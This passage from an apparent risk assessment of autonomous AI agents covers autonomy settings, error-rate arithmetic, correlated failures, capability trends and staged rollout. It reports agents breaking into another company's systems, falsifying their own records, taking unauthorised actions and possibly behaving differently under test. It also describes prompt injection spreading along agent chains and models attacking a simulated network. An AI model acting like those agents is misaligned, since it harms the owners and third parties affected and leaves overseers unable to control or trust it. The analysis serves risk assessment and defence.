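A spending limit caps what one agent can lose before somebody stops it, but a company with a thousand such agents could lose a thousand times as much. Autonomy is therefore easier to assess as several settings than as a single level. An owner can usually choose how long an agent works between human checks, how many actions it can take per day, how many agents run at once, whether agents may take irreversible actions, and whether they may create other agents or change permissions. The table shows how each class of threat tends to change when an owner loosens one of these settings.

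| Setting raised | Outside text taken as instruction | Misused authority | Poisoned add-ons and memory | Spread between agents | Harm with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between checks | A hijacked agent gets further | A wrong permission stays in use longer | A false note affects more sessions | More rounds of messages pass | Mistakes build on each other |
| Actions per day | The agent reads more hostile text | An intruder gets more done before anyone revokes access | The agent saves and reloads more notes | Each agent can contact more others | Errors rise in proportion |
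| Number of agents | One attack may work on all of them | The owner has more credentials to track | One bad add-on can reach them all | An attack has more targets | Errors rise in proportion |
| Irreversible actions | The attacker keeps the gains | Nobody can recall a wrongful payment | Deleting the note doesn't undo its effects | Cleaning the agents doesn't undo their actions | A misunderstanding becomes a loss |
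| Power to create agents or change permissions | The attacker can widen the agent's access | The agent can exceed what its owner granted | New agents can inherit the false note | An attack can create its own recipients | The agent can remove a limit that blocks its task |

A lower autonomy setting isn't always safer. Very frequent checks make people careless, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. Adding agents can reduce the misuse of authority if the owner divides a job between them so that, for example, the agent that places orders can't also change bank details.

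An assessor should look at the last row first, because an agent that can change its own permissions may be able to change the other settings too. The Australian Signals Directorate advises owners to prohibit agents from changing their own permissions. It also advises letting agents delegate work only with approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

### One serious error in 10,000 actions

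Suppose, with an invented figure, that an agent makes one serious error in every 10,000 actions. The expected number of errors a day is

agents × actions per agent per day × error rate

At an error rate of one in 10,000 actions, an agent taking 50 actions a day makes an error about every 200 days. At the same rate, a thousand agents taking 500 actions each make 50 errors a day. To get back to one error every 200 days, the larger operation would need an error rate of one in 100 million.

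Checking more often doesn't by itself reduce these errors. A daily check of the thousand agents would find about 50 new errors, and an hourly check about two. Hourly checks prevent harm only if someone can fix the cause before the next errors happen, or repair the damage before it grows.

The small operation has a different problem because its owner learns the rate of serious errors very slowly. By the rule of three used earlier, it takes 30,000 actions without a serious error to show that the rate is probably below one in 10,000. One agent taking 50 actions a day would need 600 days. The thousand agents would take 30,000 actions in under an hour and a half, but at the assumed rate they would make about three serious errors in that time, which is a good reason to gather the evidence on actions that somebody can reverse.

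### When copies fail together

These averages hold whether or not the agents fail independently, but the number of errors on the worst day depends heavily on whether they do. If errors were independent, the thousand agents would make close to 50 on most days and very rarely more than 80. But agents built on one model share its training, and often the same harness, instructions and add-ons. Suppose an update or an unfamiliar invoice format makes every agent err ten times on one day in 200, and the agents make no errors on other days. The average is still 50 a day, but all 10,000 errors come on one day, and a team that can repair 50 a day would need 200 days to catch up. A six-month trial of 180 days would have about a 40% chance of ending before the first bad day.

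METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that one model's repeated attempts at a task can be far from independent. METR, which tests AI capabilities, normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on about another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have failed all six on only one task in 64.

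Having one agent check another protects less when both have the same blind spots. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 10,000 actions and a second agent misses 1% of the errors it checks. If the two fail independently, one serious error gets through per million actions. If they share a blind spot that covers a fifth of errors, and the checker misses 1% of the rest, the rate is about one in 48,000.

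Using a different model for the checker should shrink the blind spot, but it won't help if both agents read the same false record or use the same stolen credential. Companies can also reduce shared failures by updating a few agents first and waiting before updating the rest. Neither measure would have disrupted the July attack on Hugging Face, because those agents were also influencing each other.

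### How capability is changing

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task it expects a model to complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled human would need, so it reflects the task's difficulty and not how long the agent runs. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year, so an agent approved in December 2026 could be running a far more capable model a year later under the same permissions.

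The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

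Agents also do less well at ordinary work than these tests suggest. OpenAI estimates that in October its coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Estimated success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

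Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI reports from internal work and 41 times Google's. Naam's comparison uses extrapolations instead of METR's direct measurements, and finishing a colleague's task unaided is a different standard from passing a graded test. Still, a 27-hour horizon describes success only half the time, so it doesn't justify leaving a purchasing agent alone for 27 hours. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. An error rate of one in 10,000 is a hundred times stricter than 99% success.

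#### A hardened network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a more dangerous ability, attacking company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a harder test network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network contained no planted route for an attacker.

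Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do without safeguards or active defenders, and AISI cautions that it does not reflect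 performance in public products.

Assessors usually start a list of what an agent can read, hold and send from what its credentials permit. They should treat that list as a minimum if a hijacked agent could find new weaknesses in the systems around it. A weak model that received an injected order to copy the payroll database would probably fail without a password, but a strong one might find another way in, and keep trying for the equivalent of several days' skilled work. An agent that has misunderstood its task might also get past the limits of its credentials, even if nobody has hijacked it.

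Better models also help owners. They make fewer simple mistakes, and the best resist injected instructions far longer than weaker ones do. A company could pay for the same kind of search of its own network and repair what it finds before an intruder arrives. The Australian Signals Directorate expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. How much this helps depends on repairs, because a company that finds twenty open routes has to close all of them to keep an attacker out. Owners can also use better models to take on more work. If errors become ten times rarer but the company gives its agents a hundred times as many tasks, it will have ten times as many errors.

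### Routes from an incident to a catastrophe

A wrong payment or a leaked mailbox is an ordinary incident. It could become part of a catastrophe if the same failure hit thousands of organisations, stopped a service that people depend on, or continued after people tried to end it. The evidence for these three routes is uneven.

| Route | Observed in use | Shown in tests | Argued |
|---|---|---|---|
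| One attack compromises a widely used agent everywhere | Stolen Drift tokens may have exposed more than 700 organisations, with no hijacked agent | One unread email could direct Microsoft 365 Copilot | An attacker uses such a flaw on most customers before the vendor fixes it |
| An attack spreads itself | People tried on Moltbook, apparently with little success | Hostile text passed along chains of up to five OpenClaw agents | It spreads through many thousands of agents with different owners |
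| A critical service fails | Agents caused an outage of an internal software service at OpenAI | Models took over a simulated company network | Agents disrupt power, water or hospitals for days |
| Agents act against human control | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and some falsified their own records | Agents in trials took actions that nobody had authorised | Agents pursue aims of their own and stop people from shutting them down |

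Simultaneous compromise needs the fewest new developments. Many companies use the same assistant, and a flaw in it can stay open for months, as one did in Copilot. So far, no attacker has found such a flaw first and used it widely. Wide use would make discovery more likely, since only one of the targets has to notice. An attacker might do more damage by choosing a few hundred banks or hospitals than by writing to everybody.

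An attack keeps spreading only if each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average. Agents with different owners still have few ways to write to each other, though that may change as products such as Dots get their own email addresses. On a busy public network, people also read some of the messages and vendors can block a known text, which was not the case in the tests where attacks succeeded.

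Whether the failure of a critical service becomes a catastrophe depends mostly on whether people can run the service without the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. It gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Nobody would notice until an intruder exploited a weakness that the updates would have fixed. If several hospitals used the same scheduling agent and it failed at all of them on the same day, each would need staff who could still schedule by hand. AISI's test covered a company network, so it doesn't show that a model could reach critical infrastructure equipment.

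Agents have shown some of the abilities they would need to act against human control, but whether they would have a motive is disputed. Models can now break into networks, and agents have crossed boundaries that they recognised in their own reasoning. Longer time horizons would let them carry out longer plans. The Five Eyes guidance also warns that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, so a clean test is less reassuring. However, no incident described here involved an aim unrelated to an assigned task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face lost their access when the company shut them out. Of the four routes, this one has the least direct evidence and could do the most harm. The precautions are modest by comparison. Credentials that a person can cancel without the agent's cooperation, and permissions that the agent can't change, also protect against the other three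 routes.

### How far to follow the Five Eyes advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether the organisation could simplify or abolish a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent. They advise this caution partly because security tools for agents have gaps, standards are unfinished, and rules written for employees don't always work for software. The scale calculation also supports their advice. A company would have to observe a great many actions to show that an agent errs less than once in 10,000, and it shouldn't use irreversible actions to collect that evidence.

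Read literally, though, the advice would rule out much of what people already use agents for. A personal assistant couldn't read a mailbox, because mailboxes are sensitive, and a security operations agent would be of little use without staff records and system logs. The guidance is also inconsistent, because it recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never proposed any. In its July 2026 statement, the Australian Signals Directorate put the same position more flexibly, saying that organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand autonomy as confidence and assurance mature.

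Supporters of wider use can argue that delay is risky too. Attackers don't have to follow the guidance, and a security team that reviews every alert by hand may leave an intruder active for half an hour. Agents should also be compared with people, who misread invoices and, in Anthropic's experiment, approved most of the dangerous commands that an automatic check blocked. Better models should be able to take on work that was too risky for older ones.

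The last argument needs the most care, because a better model improves average performance, but the losses that matter come from rare cases. In Canale's simulated security team, a model acting alone was faster than people but contained only about half as many attacks.

The advice works better when an owner applies it to individual actions rather than whole jobs. Reading a contract to draft a summary can be low-risk even though the contract is sensitive, provided the agent cannot send data out and reads no outside text. Changing a supplier's bank details is high-risk even in the smallest business. An owner who sorts actions this way can apply the Five Eyes limit to irreversible actions and still let the agent do other useful work.

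### Raising autonomy in stages

Both versions of the official advice recommend increasing autonomy gradually, but they leave open how much evidence is enough. An owner can make a rough estimate for honest mistakes. If people have checked a number of cases and found no serious error, the largest yearly loss that is still consistent with that record is about

actions per year × largest loss per action × 3 ÷ cases checked

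Suppose the furniture workshop's owner has checked 300 of the agent's draft orders and found nothing seriously wrong. The true error rate could still be about 1%, so if the agent then placed 1,000 orders a year by itself, up to ten could be bad. With a $200 limit per order, the loss would be up to about $2,000 a year. The owner can accept that, lower the limit or check more drafts.

The estimate doesn't cover attacks or shared failures, which could make every order in a day wrong. Those risks require the bank or the finance system to enforce a cap on total spending by all agents, such as $500 a day.

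| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Work on copies or invented data, with no effect on live systems | A map of inputs, private stores, outlets and actions; a named person responsible |
| Propose | Use live data, with a person approving each change | Results from adaptive attacks and obstacle tests on the whole product; a rehearsed shutdown |
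| Act within caps | Take low-value, reversible actions alone | Enough checked proposals to bring the estimated loss within what the owner accepts; a successful reversal of each type of action |
| Expand | Run more agents, work faster or go longer between checks | A joint test of all connected agents; a total cap that holds if every copy fails at once; a way to do the work without them |

If reviewers approve proposals out of habit, a clean record is little evidence that the agent is reliable. The owner should compare the proposals with the connected services' own records and plant a few bad proposals to see whether the reviewers catch them. The Five Eyes guidance recommends testing at different levels of autonomy, with and without other agents present, so a good result at one stage shouldn't count as evidence that the agent is ready for the next.

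The owner should raise one setting at a time, and only when evidence from the current stage indicates that they could bear the worst plausible loss at the next. An agent that crosses a boundary should go back a stage, even if it did no damage, and stay there until someone has found the cause. It should also go back a stage when the vendor changes the model or the owner connects a new service, and stay there until it has passed the tests again. A person should keep control of serious irreversible actions and changes to the agent's own permissions at every stage.
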